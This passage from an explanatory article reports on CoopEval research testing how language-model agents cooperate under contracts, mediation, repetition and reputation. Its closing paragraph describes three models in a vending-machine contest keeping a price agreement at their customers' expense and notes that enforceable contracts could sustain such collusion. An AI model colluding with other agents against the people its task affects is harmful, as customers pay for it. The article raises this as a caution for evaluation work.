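A cooperator now earns 3 whatever the co-player does, so it no longer needs to predict or trust the co-player. Signing is also in both players' interest, because without the contract two selfish players would earn 1 each. A promise to cooperate would not achieve this, because a promise alone does not change the payoffs.

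The contract also reverses the direction of naive training. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, an agent under the contract earns 3 by cooperating and 1 + q by defecting. The slope of the agent's payoff in its own probability of cooperating is 2 − q, which is positive for every q, compared with −(1 + q) without the contract. Two naive learners that had signed this contract should therefore learn to cooperate even in single-round games. Tewolde and colleagues tested only released models and leave models fine-tuned for these games to future work.

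### Why contracts and mediation did best

A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player earns:

| | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than either other move, and it earns more when the co-player also delegates. As with the contract, the player can read this from the table without working out anyone's strategy. Tewolde calls this property strategic legibility and suggests that it explains why both mechanisms did well. But when the game is repeated, a model has to predict how its current move will affect the co-player's later moves, and many models do this poorly.

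In most settings, at least one design won every player's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and the players then signed the winning contract at an even higher rate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o earned 24 per cent of the possible gain under mediation, compared with 76 to 87 per cent for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini versions.

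Contracts outperform repetition overall because of their results in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the public goods game, a player that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also punishes the third player, whereas a contract can penalize only the free-rider. Repetition did better in the trust game, where models had more trouble designing a good contract. Contracts also did worst of all the mechanisms in a Stag Hunt that the researchers ran as a check, with an average payoff of 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.96 for basic reputation. This may be because players who need only to coordinate gain little from a complicated agreement.

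Payments between players don't change the average payoff across players, but a badly chosen contract can still leave a player who signs it worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

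### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models achieved 77 per cent of the gain from cooperation with a fixed partner, but only 41 or 36 per cent when partners changed. Reputation is harder to use because punishing one defection can lead to more punishment across the group, whereas with a fixed partner the damage stays within one pair. Suppose everyone defects against a player that has defected in any of its last three games. If one player defects by mistake, its next three partners defect against it. Each of those partners now has a defection on its own record, so three more players defect against each of them.

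The extended records are meant to prevent this by showing whether a past defection was a justified punishment. But a player must then trace who did what to whom over several rounds, and the models did worse with this information than without it. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in their reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms.

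The models also used the records mainly to punish defection. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with one that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good reputation was therefore worth little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with basic reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, although more expected rounds should make a good record more valuable.

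Tewolde cautions that these results concern particular implementations. The players had no way to agree on what counts as a justified defection, and a system with a shared norm might do much better.

### Why selection helped

The last column of the large table comes from a simulation that started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. A model's share grew faster the more it earned against the current population. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out because it sometimes cooperated, and the average fell further.

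Defectors normally earn more than cooperators, so they spread. A mechanism such as the contract above can reverse this. With a payment of 3, cooperators earn more whatever their share of the population, so they spread from any starting point.

Repeating the game supports cooperation only when enough players reciprocate. With CoopEval's payoffs and an 80 per cent chance of another round, tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting once more than a quarter of the population uses it. Several of the six models reciprocated enough to benefit, and the share of the population made up of poor cooperators fell. In the public goods game, this shift raised the gain achieved under repetition from 33 to 99 per cent.

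These figures are better evidence of the direction of selection than of its speed, because over 1,000 steps even small differences in payoff lead to near extinction. The simulation also selected among six fixed models without altering them. That may explain why repetition led to cooperation here but not in the naive training by Piche and colleagues, since selection can favour a reciprocal model that already exists, while training has to produce one from a model that may reciprocate only weakly. Group size also matters. CoopEval's groups had two or three players, whereas selection favoured selfish assistants in the large anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

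### What the mechanisms need in practice

Repetition and reputation depend on agents keeping the same identities. If strangers start by cooperating, an agent that takes a new identity after every round can defect each time and earn 5 points instead of 3. Deterring this requires a penalty of more than 2 points for each new identity. Reputation also needs accurate records that agents cannot forge, and repetition only works if the same agents are likely to meet again.

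Mediation works even between strangers who meet once, but the players must trust the mediator to follow its published rule when it acts for them. A dishonest mediator could cooperate for one player and defect for the other, leaving the first with nothing. The mediator also has to know which players have delegated to it.

A contract needs someone to detect defections and collect the payments. If the enforcer detects only half of all defections, the payment must be above 4 instead of above 2 to have the same effect. Players must also be able to transfer the payoffs. They can usually transfer money, but an agent cannot easily compensate another for a lost opportunity or leaked information.

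These mechanisms can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. In the vending-machine contest, an enforceable contract with a large enough fine for undercutting could have kept all three models to their price agreement, at their customers' expense. Tewolde therefore wants tests of these mechanisms to record who benefits and who is harmed, as well as how much the agents cooperate.
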